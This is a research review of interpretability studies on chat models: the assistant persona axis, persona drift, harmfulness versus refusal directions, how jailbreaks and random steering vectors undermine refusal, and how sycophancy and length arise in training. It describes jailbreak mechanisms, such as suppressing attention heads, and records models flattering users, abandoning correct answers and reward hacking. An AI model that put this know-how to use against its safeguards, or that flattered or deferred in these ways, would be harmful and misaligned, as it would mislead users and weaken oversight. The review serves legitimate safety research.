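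The axis gives some support to the claim that a few behaviors absorb most changes, with two reservations. First, the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on 18,777 answers to ordinary chat messages. The rest probably concerns what the answer is about and how its sentences are built. Second, the axis is not one of the four suspected behaviors, which are refusal, sycophancy, hedging and length. The traits closest to its assistant end include "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", and those at the far end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". If the axis absorbs changes, the four behaviors may shift because the model has stopped acting as the assistant.

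A version of the axis exists before post-training. When the researchers fed the chat model's role-played answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and repeated the analysis, they found nearly identical components. This is limited evidence, because a pirate's speech differs from a consultant's and any model that represents style will reflect that. A steering test is more convincing. The researchers added the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have linked the assistant to a direction that already represented helpful people, and to have added associations such as being an AI.

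### Pushing a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behavior by first steering the chat models away from the assistant. They used 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that an unsteered model usually plays while still describing itself as an AI. Steered models more often took on the character's identity. In the debugger role, for example, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Qwen took on human personas more often than nonhuman ones, Gemma did the reverse, and Llama took on both equally often. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose.

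They then steered the models toward the assistant during jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time under these jailbreaks, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the same questions plainly. Steering substantially reduced harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still answered but changed the content, for instance suggesting a boycott of a polluting business instead of sabotage. So steering along the axis can change how harmful a model's answers are without changing its refusal rate much.

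Steering pushes every activation, including those that were fine. The researchers therefore also tried activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

In the formula, h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. They set τ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the cap at several neighboring layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

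Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is close to the test that the concentration claim needs, which is whether preventing movement along one direction prevents much of the change. The result is limited because the researchers chose the layers and the cap using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the trade-off may be worse on new ones. They also chose jailbreaks that work by changing the model's persona, which are the kind that capping a persona axis should be best at stopping.

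### Persona drift in conversation

Models also move away from the assistant end of the axis without a jailbreak attempt. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, personal troubles, or the nature of AI. The chat models stayed near their default position in the coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user.

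*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a similar finding for assigned characters. In a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its character within eight rounds of talking to itself. They attributed this to the model attending less and less to its system prompt. That can't be the explanation here, because the chat models had no system prompt.

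Drift seems to be abrupt rather than gradual, with the model's position on the axis depending on the latest user message. The researchers converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that summarize their meaning, then used those to predict the model's position in its next answer. The messages predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in position (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The second figure should be much higher if each message moved the model a little further from its previous position. However, a message about grief usually comes from a conversation that has been about grief all along, so this regression cannot fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones.

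The models stayed in their default character when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. They left it when users demanded that they reflect on their own nature or describe what they experience, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful. This change can be reversed. In one conversation, a jailbreak had made Qwen act as a dealer in illicit information, and a series of requests for ordinary explanations brought it back into the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused a new one in half of the repeated runs.

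Position on the axis only moderately predicts behavior. The researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with ten questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The position in the first answer correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. Position also gives little information about which character has replaced the default one. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

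Some of the suspected behaviors do change as a conversation goes on. In one conversation about machine consciousness, Qwen began with careful qualifications but dropped them as the user pressed. It ended up calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" and dismissing the family's worries. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen kept the qualifications and didn't flatter the user. Hedging and sycophancy both changed with the axis here, but this is a single conversation, chosen because it went badly.

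### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with coding-agent sessions, which can run for hours. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors. Their main comparison used one session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They gave 23 models from ten organizations the context up to each of 12 points in the session, then asked short questions unrelated to the task. Each question went to a separate copy of the session, so no answer could affect a later one. The matched control was meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

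A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. If asked for a favorite programming language, a model would score 3 for saying it has no personal preferences and 0 for choosing Python. On the five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score was 0.83 points lower. Llama 3.3 70B's score barely changed, and Cohere's small Command R7B became slightly more assistant-like.

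The drop depended heavily on the kind of question. These are averages over six of the models that drifted:

| Kind of question | Example | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the user | "Are we friends?" | 0.63 |
| The model as a coder | "What kind of code do you find most beautiful?" | 0.61 |
| Preferences | "What's your favorite book?" | 0.42 |
| Experiences | "Do you ever get tired?" | 0.40 |
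| Identity | "What is your name?" | 0.09 |

Factual questions, such as the product of 7 and 8, showed no drop in 21 of the 22 models tested, which rules out general damage from a long input. This result doesn't show that the assistant manner is more sensitive than other aspects of style, because an answer like "56" has no style to change.

Answers also got longer. When Ding and colleagues asked four Anthropic models for one command with no introduction, the models' median answers were 2.3 to 7.9 times as long after the coding session as after the filler. The effect depended on how much freedom the instruction left. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no change when the instruction fixed the exact output, and its answers were slightly shorter than after the filler when it was asked for one sentence.

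So hedging went down, at least in the sense of disclaiming feelings and preferences, and answers often got longer. The 25 questions include no harmful requests and no disputes over a correct answer, so they can't show whether refusal or the usual forms of sycophancy would have changed more.

Starting levels explain some of the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no drop, but it scored only 0.88 after the filler, so it had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.62 after the filler and stayed there, so it seems to have been steadier.

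As in the shorter conversations, the change did not build up slowly. Sonnet 4.5 showed it at the first step of the session, Haiku 4.5 by the fifth and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth. Compaction, in which the agent software condenses the earlier conversation to save space, made no difference on average across 169 cases. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real one. A simple explanation is imitation, since every model in the main comparison was reading a transcript written by a Claude model and may have picked up its manner.

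The size of the effect depends on which judge grades it. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell by 0.17 points according to a Claude judge but rose by 0.12 according to a GPT judge, and the average over five judges was a drop of 0.04. The judges agreed more closely on how models rank by drift. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01, so newer models are not uniformly steadier.

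These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed in character while coding. But Lu and colleagues measured the models' position during the coding, while Ding and colleagues interrupted it with personal questions, a kind that moves a model away from the assistant. The filler control got the same questions, so the coding session must have added something, perhaps by making the models easier to move.

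Ding and colleagues also tested whether the session changes behavior by shifting the model along the assistant axis. In Qwen3-32B, they measured this shift and added the same amount back at layer 32. As they increased the strength, the model's position on the axis recovered but its behavior did not, and the score fell by 0.24. This is direct evidence against that explanation, but the test was limited because they steered at only one layer. Lu and colleagues found that capping had no useful effect unless they applied it at several layers.

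### Separating harmfulness from refusal

When a jailbreak works, the model may have failed to represent the request as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmful and answered anyway. Measurements along the refusal direction can't distinguish these cases, because that direction may partly encode harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining the activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template that follows it. They had noticed that deleting the template tokens made a model much less likely to refuse, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

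The model's mistakes, accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, help separate how it represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. When it accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the chat template they were close to those for other accepted requests. The activations therefore reflect the request's content at the first position and the model's upcoming response at the second. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

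Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone are not enough to show that the two directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

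The first of these results is stronger. "No" is also a word of refusal, and adding the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was for a bomb. With that direction added, the model would answer "No" about the cake whether or not its judgment of the cake had changed. In the comments on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. Even so, the model represents harmfulness, and refusal can vary separately from that representation.

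### What jailbreaks change

When Zhao and colleagues applied these measurements to jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal was still high for some jailbreaks. Later studies have looked at which kinds of attack leave the harmfulness signal high.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied attacks that surround a harmful request with a fictional role and setting. They wrote a benign twin for each request, with the same topic and form but no harmful aim. Let r be the difference in average activations between harmful and benign requests without role-play, and δ the same difference with it. They report

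ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²,

which is 1 if role-play leaves the original contrast at full strength and 0 if none of it remains. Among requests that the model refused plainly but answered under role-play, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request. Over the tokens that introduce the answer, it was 0.09 to 0.14. These figures come from the late layers of three models.

ρ at the start of the answer was also low, at 0.26 to 0.30, when the model kept refusing despite the role-play. Most of the weakening therefore happens whether or not the attack succeeds. This complicates the obvious reading that the model still represents the harm but no longer acts on it. Either the last part of the drop matters a great deal, or this contrast is only one of the things that decide the outcome.

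Interventions show that activations at the start of the answer affect refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusal by adding the lost contrast back. In the best settings this worked for every request, but they tested it on the same requests they had used to compute the contrast. On new requests, they reversed the average shift caused by one part of the role-play. This often reduced harmful answers, most reliably when the prompt assigned no persona. But reversing the shift from the fictional scenario also raised refusal of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.4 in Gemma-2-9B, so the edit apparently made the models more inclined to refuse in general.

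*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that three kinds of attack affect the harmfulness and refusal signals differently in Llama-3.1-8B, measured at layer 27 before the model had written anything. Attacks that assign a persona left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal, which fits the role-play results. Attacks that reword the request produced a low harmfulness signal and a high refusal signal. Attacks that disguise the request as computer code lowered both signals, so the request looked much like a benign prompt.

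The reworded attacks succeeded even though the refusal signal at layer 27 was high, so a high reading there does not guarantee a refusal. Layer 27 is near the end of a 32-layer model and may come after the point where the signal has its effect. Rewording can also remove some of what made a request look harmful, in which case a lower harmfulness signal is partly accurate.

Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returned while the model wrote its answer, strongly for the persona and reworded attacks and more weakly for the code attacks. They describe this as the model recognizing harmful content as it produces it. But they built the direction for this stage by contrasting harmful answers with benign ones, so harmful answers should score high on it.

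A third study, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, seems at first to contradict the others. Yin, Han and Li (2026) report that the refusal direction itself stays active in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat during successful attacks. They traced the signal to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Attacks suppressed some heads in the early layers but left others in the middle layers at least as active as before. Intervening on only eight of the heads that attacks suppress raised harmful compliance with plain requests from 0% to over 95%. Yin and colleagues note that suppressing those heads is therefore enough for a jailbreak, though real attacks may also use other routes.

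The conflict may come from the choice of layer. Yin and colleagues took their refusal direction for Llama-3-8B from layer 12. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate later. Yin and colleagues' refusal direction may therefore largely represent harmfulness. If so, the studies agree that under many attacks the harm signal persists through the middle layers but doesn't lead to a refusal signal in later ones.

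Role-play attacks could break that link by changing the model's persona. The capping results suggest this, since holding a model near the assistant persona removed more than half of the harmful answers. The same explanation seems unlikely to cover a request disguised as code, which gives the model no character to play.

### One mechanism or several?

The best case for a common mechanism is in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), which tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all now old. For each effective type, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector, the average activation with the jailbreak minus the average without it. Most pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers then reran jailbreaks that had succeeded, subtracting a single type's vector while the model ran. On average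 across types, 0% to 14% still succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

This shows that the attacks have a common remedy, but not that they have a common cause. Every jailbreak vector points away from plain harmful requests, which models refuse, so subtracting any of these vectors pushes the model back toward refusing. A strong enough push would undo any jailbreak, however it worked. Comparing with a random vector does not control for this. The concern is realistic, because Chowdhury and colleagues caused refusals of benign requests with a similar edit. Ball and colleagues also looked for a cause, and found that effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models, but larger reductions did not clearly go with more effective jailbreaks.

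Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded the opposite, that different attacks exploit different features. They studied 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods on five models, and trained probes to predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the attack would succeed. When the test prompts used the same methods as the training prompts, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in every model and over 80% in three. When they were tested on a method left out of training, their accuracy was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing.

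That inference is also premature. Success rates varied widely between methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe can do well on such data by identifying the method, and it would then fail on a new method even if all the methods worked the same way inside the model.

The more direct measurements suggest that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms. The three kinds of attack that Chua and colleagues compared moved the harmfulness and refusal signals in three different combinations. Even the parts of one role-play prompt can act through different components. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues reduced harmful answers by 56 percentage points by undoing the fictional scenario's effect on three attention heads at layer 15. The most influential site they found for the instructions after the request was a different type of component, at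 layer 10. These effects might still converge later, as the effects of different refusal vectors do, which would explain why one vector can undo so many attacks.

The case for a single direction is even weaker outside jailbreaks. A model moves along the assistant axis when a user discloses something painful, but not when a user asks for a checklist. A coding session changed how Qwen3-32B talked about itself, and restoring the model's earlier position on the axis did not reverse that change.

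## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Comparing chat models with their base models tests the origin claim, that post-training created the directions along which chat models change. Post-training may have created a habit that the base model lacks, amplified one that it already shows, or selected one that it can produce but rarely does and made it the default. A version of the assistant axis exists in base models, which fits amplification or selection better than creation.

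Nearly all the evidence that follows a habit through the stages of training concerns sycophancy.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yao and colleagues tested 13 saved versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models belong to five lineages built from four base models. Two of the lineages, OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, have public versions from the intermediate stages of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The third is a round of reinforcement learning.

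The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence in favor of one option. The 40 added sentences differed in the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the wording. The researchers measured how much each sentence shifted the model's answer probabilities, which can change even when the answer stays the same.

The sentences moved every base model toward the named option, and their relative influence was much the same in base models as in the released models. For instance, a professor's statement usually counted for more than one from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons, four datasets and five lineages, base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mainly increased the lead of the models' preferred answer, by a factor of between two and twenty. Released models therefore tended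 to switch answers less often than their base models, although the sentences influenced them just as strongly.

Some of this apparent deference is just a response to an option being mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the user's own opinion added only about 1 to the log-odds beyond the effect of that mention, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Post-training raised this addition to the log-odds to between 2 and 4 in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and left it about the same in the two lineages built on Llama-3.1. So base models give some weight to the user's opinion, and some post-training recipes increase that weight.

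The result was different when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that gave usable second answers mostly kept their first. They abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5 on its least firm answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The tendency to abandon answers was present after SFT in both lineages with intermediate versions. DPO then reduced it in Tülu-3, but it grew at every stage in OLMo-2. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, and that giving up an answer under pushback comes from post-training.

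Chat formatting could undermine this conclusion, because a base model has little or no experience with the chat template. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the prompts that contained a claim in both plain text and the chat template. The template changed each sentence's effect on a base model by at most 1.3 in log-odds, so the first half of the conclusion seems to hold. But they tested pushback only in the chat template, and the base models may have kept their answers because they processed a second user message poorly in that format.

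There is evidence that this matters. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) showed two base models a description of a helpful assistant and a few sample exchanges, none of which included a challenge, then sent them nearly the same objection. The Llama-3.1-8B base model gave up 48% of its correct answers and the Gemma-2-9B base model gave up 58%, compared with 72% and 75% for their chat versions. Both studies used exam questions from MMLU. Sun and colleagues' objection also asked for a "best guess", which may have invited a new answer. Even so, the results suggest that these base models have the habit to some degree.

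### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two papers from overlapping teams show how much the format can change the answer. In July 2026, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reported in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that base models rarely follow misleading cues, such as a suggested answer or a wrongly labeled example. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and wrongly with it. Llama-3.1-8B's base model switched in this way on 11 questions, and its chat version on about 5,950. Four of the five base models produced less than 4% as many switches as their chat versions, while Qwen2.5's produced more.

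Gupta, Zhang and Jin revisited the question in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026) and found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format. A model can switch away from a correct answer only if it gave one first, so counts from that format make base models look more resistant than they are. In plain text, base models often switched. Post-training significantly reduced switching in four of the six families on questions that both the base and post-trained versions answered correctly.

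The July paper also examined the models' activations and concluded that post-training amplifies the directions for these biases three- to fivefold. However, only the base-model figure subtracts what a probe can predict from the question alone, so the base and chat figures aren't directly comparable. For the suggested-answer cue, a direction built from base-model activations separated the questions on which the chat model switched answers from the others with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.83 in the chat models. This means the base models' activations already carried a good part of that signal.

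In October, Gupta and colleagues then tested how little training would bring out the behavior in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. The model then followed cues at least as often as Tülu-3's SFT version, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Eight attention heads were responsible for much of this cue-following. When the researchers reset those heads to their outputs without the cue, 54% to 73% of the switched answers returned to the correct option, compared with at most 3% for random heads. They had identified these heads in Meta's chat model, and other tests indicated that the heads were already active in base models.

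Even without post-training, adding eight generic turns of dialogue before each question raised the share of questions that the base model answered with the cued option from 22% to 69%. The test used questions on which a chat model had followed the cue. The same eight texts did not increase the cue's effect when they were written as questions and answers without chat roles. Something about being in a conversation seems to activate a mechanism that the model had already learned in pretraining.

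Later training then strengthened the effect of cues, which grew in 12 of 13 comparisons between DPO and the final round of reinforcement learning. This evidence is limited, because these heads played only a modest part in sycophancy outside multiple choice, and the model trained on 200 examples answered only about half of the questions correctly without a cue. But the same heads also contributed when models retracted an answer under challenge. Resetting them reversed 75% of retractions in a small Gemma chat model and 44% in the Llama chat model. Sycophancy under pushback may therefore depend partly on components that existed before post-training.

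### Addressing someone

If conversation triggers sycophancy, a model might be reacting to the presence of a conversation partner. Sun and colleagues tested this idea. They use the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term "addressivity" for the quality of being directed at someone, which distinguishes an answer from a continuation of a text.

They used sparse autoencoders to look for an addressivity feature, comparing inputs that had the same content but different cues. One set of inputs had instructions such as "Respond to what the user says", and the other had instructions such as "Continue the following text". They chose the feature whose average activation differed most between the two sets. They found other features by changing the chat template, or by changing "I think" to "my friend thinks".

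Base models have such features too. The researchers edited each model so that it could no longer write along a feature's direction, then asked it who was being addressed in a chat among four people. Base and chat models had similar accuracy before the edit, and accuracy fell in most cases for both.

The features steered sycophancy consistently only in the chat models. Sun and colleagues measured whether models gave in to pushback, showed several kinds of excessive support in answers to personal questions and, for the chat models, changed position in a debate. Steering produced a significant change in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma-2-9B's chat model and 54 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B's. It did so in 0 of 32 comparisons for Gemma's base model and 4 of 32 for Llama's.

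As a control, they steered the chat models with random features at the same layers and strengths, and reported no such effect. This control rules out a general disturbance more convincingly as the cause of the increases than as the cause of the decreases. One measure was how often the model adopted a questionable framing of a moral dispute, relative to people. Llama scored 0.36 without steering and between 0.22 and 0.30 with steering to suppress sycophancy, but random features also gave 0.24 to 0.28. The samples differ, because the random features were tested on only 100 examples per benchmark. Steering to increase sycophancy raised the score to between 0.42 and 0.46, and no random feature came close to that on average.

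The comparison with base models has a bigger problem because the steering strengths were often much larger in the chat models. For the conversational feature in Gemma, the strength was 70 in the chat model and 7 in the base model, and the two models' features were different. The base models were also not tested with random features.

A second experiment addresses part of this by steering both versions with the same feature, taken from the base model. The models judged posts whose writers were in the wrong according to human readers. Steering made Llama's chat model side with the writer 37 percentage points more often, and its base model 20 points more often. In Gemma, the increases were 8 points and half a point. The effect is stronger after post-training, but in Llama it was clearly there before.

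Sun and colleagues also post-trained two Gemma base models themselves, replacing the role name "user" with "John". The resulting models were about as sycophantic toward five other names as toward John, so the sycophancy did not depend on the particular name. SFT alone produced most of the sycophancy, but how much it added depended on the base model. In the 2-billion-parameter model, SFT raised the share of correct answers abandoned under pushback from 2% to 63%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, that share was 58% before SFT and 59% after, although the model became much more validating when people described their problems.

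### How preference training rewards length and agreement

SFT teaches by example, whereas preference training changes how often a model produces the kinds of answer it can already write. In the usual setup, training maximizes a reward R while penalizing distance from the model it started with, π_ref. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

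π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. The odds between two answers are therefore multiplied by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their rewards. Suppose a model writes one long answer for every four short ones, and the reward model scores the long one higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up writing the long answer about 65% of the time. The reward model needs only a slight taste for length to change the model's habits substantially. An answer with zero probability at the start would keep it, so in theory this kind of training amplifies and never creates.

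Length was an early example. According to Lamparth and colleagues, two 2024 studies, by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, documented that length was linked to reward and that models became wordy as a result, in both reward-model training and DPO. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still calls writing style, especially length, the most common target for models that exploit their reward. It explains that a single reward score captures length more easily than a subtle quality like conciseness.

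Several newer reward models complicate this account because they penalize length. Fein and colleagues gave each model a choice between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. When both solutions were about 180 words long, an older model did no better than chance, but when the correct one was padded to nearly 480 words, the model usually chose it. The newer models that penalize length chose the correct solution less often when it was padded than when it was short. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. A chat model trained with one of these reward models could learn to be too brief.

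Correcting one habit can also shift another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended trivia questions wrong. In four training runs per setting, neither side effect appeared without the penalty. This is a direct sign that two of the four behaviors, length and expressed confidence, are coupled during training, even if they turn out to have separate directions.

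The usual explanation for agreement with users is similar to the one for length. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred in one of Anthropic's datasets. A reward model trained on such data would learn to score agreement higher. But agreement can also increase when the preference data don't favor it.

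### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B at successive training stages by challenging correct answers to 1,000 questions in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

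The preference data contained almost no examples that could teach this behavior. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. A judge model classified 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

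The cause seems to be which model wrote each answer. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. DPO on such pairs favors a reward close to ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the writers of the preferred and rejected answers assign to an answer y. It therefore pushes the student toward whatever the first writer does more than the second, including behaviors that neither showed in the data. When challenged, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

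To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. Training only on the two Qwen models' answers produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels produced a rate of 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 examples that looked most responsible made little difference, so the signal must be spread thinly over the data. SFT on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

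The student may have learned something broader than agreement. Several of the challenges were orders to correct the answer, so a student that had learned to follow instructions more closely would also score higher. Either way, this is spillover in a realistic training pipeline, as expected if a few assistant-style behaviors absorb most changes. But swapping the labels on the same prompts and answers moved sycophancy in the opposite direction, which is evidence against the stronger claim of generality.

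### An assistant without post-training

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* reports the most extreme test of how much post-training has to add. It kept Qwen3-4B-Base frozen and trained one steering vector for each of the 36 layers, or three per layer in the better runs, to predict conversations from Tülu-3's SFT data. The vectors contained between 92,000 and 276,000 numbers in total, at most about 0.007% of the model's size.

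A judge model scored the steered model on 25 tasks for helpfulness, coherence, following instructions and ending its turns, and the best runs came close to the official chat model. Some runs used only 100 conversations. The steered model was weakest at ending its turns. Even with a good set of vectors, it typically started writing the user's messages too after six to eight exchanges.

Vectors this small can't hold much knowledge of how assistants talk, so most of it must already be in the base model. This fits the result with 200 training examples. However, it may be weaker evidence about what models learn from pretraining on ordinary text. According to the July paper by Gupta and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. If they did the same for Qwen3, the base model had already learned from an assistant's writing.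 Repeating the experiment on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots existed would settle this question. The evaluation was also small, its author sometimes disagreed with the scores, and it didn't measure refusal, sycophancy, hedging or length.

### Which habits post-training creates

The assistant character is the clearest case of selection. Base models already weigh a user's stated opinion, and some post-training recipes amplify this habit. Giving up an answer under pushback is harder to classify. Chat models do it by default and most base models don't, but a few sample exchanges can bring it out in some base models, so "selected, then amplified" describes it better than "created". Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model, which went from 2% to 63%, is the best candidate for creation. The evidence on length comes from reward models and suggests amplification in a direction that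 depends on the recipe. None of these studies compares the length of base and chat models' ordinary answers.

Post-training may reduce hedging in factual answers but increase it in personal advice. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize hedging in factual answers, even correct ones. Post-training also makes a model's answer probabilities more extreme than its accuracy warrants. Yet chat models are far less direct than base models when people ask for personal advice. Sun and colleagues measured how much more often models avoid giving clear guidance than people do. On moral disputes, the difference was 17 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B's base model and 83 for its chat model. For Llama, the figures were 25 and 75. The base models were prompted in a plain question-and-answer format, which may encourage blunt replies, and indirectness is not exactly hedging. Still, these figures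 suggest that if fine-tuning pulls a chat model back toward its base model, its advice would become more direct.

None of these comparisons includes refusal, which is the most important gap because refusal is the best-studied of the four behaviors. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal seems to form at the template tokens after the user's message, which suggests that post-training at least attaches refusal to the chat format. The ability to recognize a harmful request could easily come from pretraining. To help separate the effects of the two stages, researchers could fine-tune a base model on a few hundred harmless exchanges that contain no refusals, as in the experiment with 200 examples, then ask it how to rob a bank. If it refused, and if the refusal direction from the chat model controlled that refusal, post-training would have selected this behavior too.

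## Steering experiments that measure untargeted behaviors

Steering is a good way to test whether a few assistant-style behaviors absorb most changes made to a chat model, because a random vector of the same length provides a matched control. If they do, those behaviors should shift under almost any vector.

### Random vectors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models with random vectors that targeted no behavior. They used 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. For each of 1,000 random directions, they added one fixed vector to the activations of every token at a middle layer. Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 3.8% of the time. Rates ranged from 1% to 13% depending on the model and the prompt (an earlier version of the paper gave 2% to 27%). A judge model graded the answers and counted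 incoherent ones as safe. Human annotators agreed with it on 94 of 100 answers it had called harmful.

Korznikov and colleagues used large vectors, 0.75 times as long as a typical activation in Llama and 0.5 times as long in Qwen. A random vector is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so adding one of relative length 0.75 turns the activation by about 37 degrees. Even so, Llama's accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by less than 1%. Longer vectors did more damage to refusal. At twice the length of a typical activation, 18% of the vectors made Llama comply with one request for weapon-making instructions. The larger Llama-3.1-70B was no safer, and random vectors produced about 25% compliance when the researchers tuned their length to be as harmful as possible.

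This seems to conflict with the common observation that adding a random vector of moderate size usually just rephrases the answer. The control run by Ong and colleagues fits that observation, since random directions barely moved their scores. The small size of the vectors is probably part of the explanation. On Gemma-3-4B, the trait vectors in their study were at most 0.06 times as long as a typical activation, enough to turn it by about 3 degrees. Even at 7.5 times that length, the multiple they used for the control, a vector is only 0.45 times as long as a typical activation.

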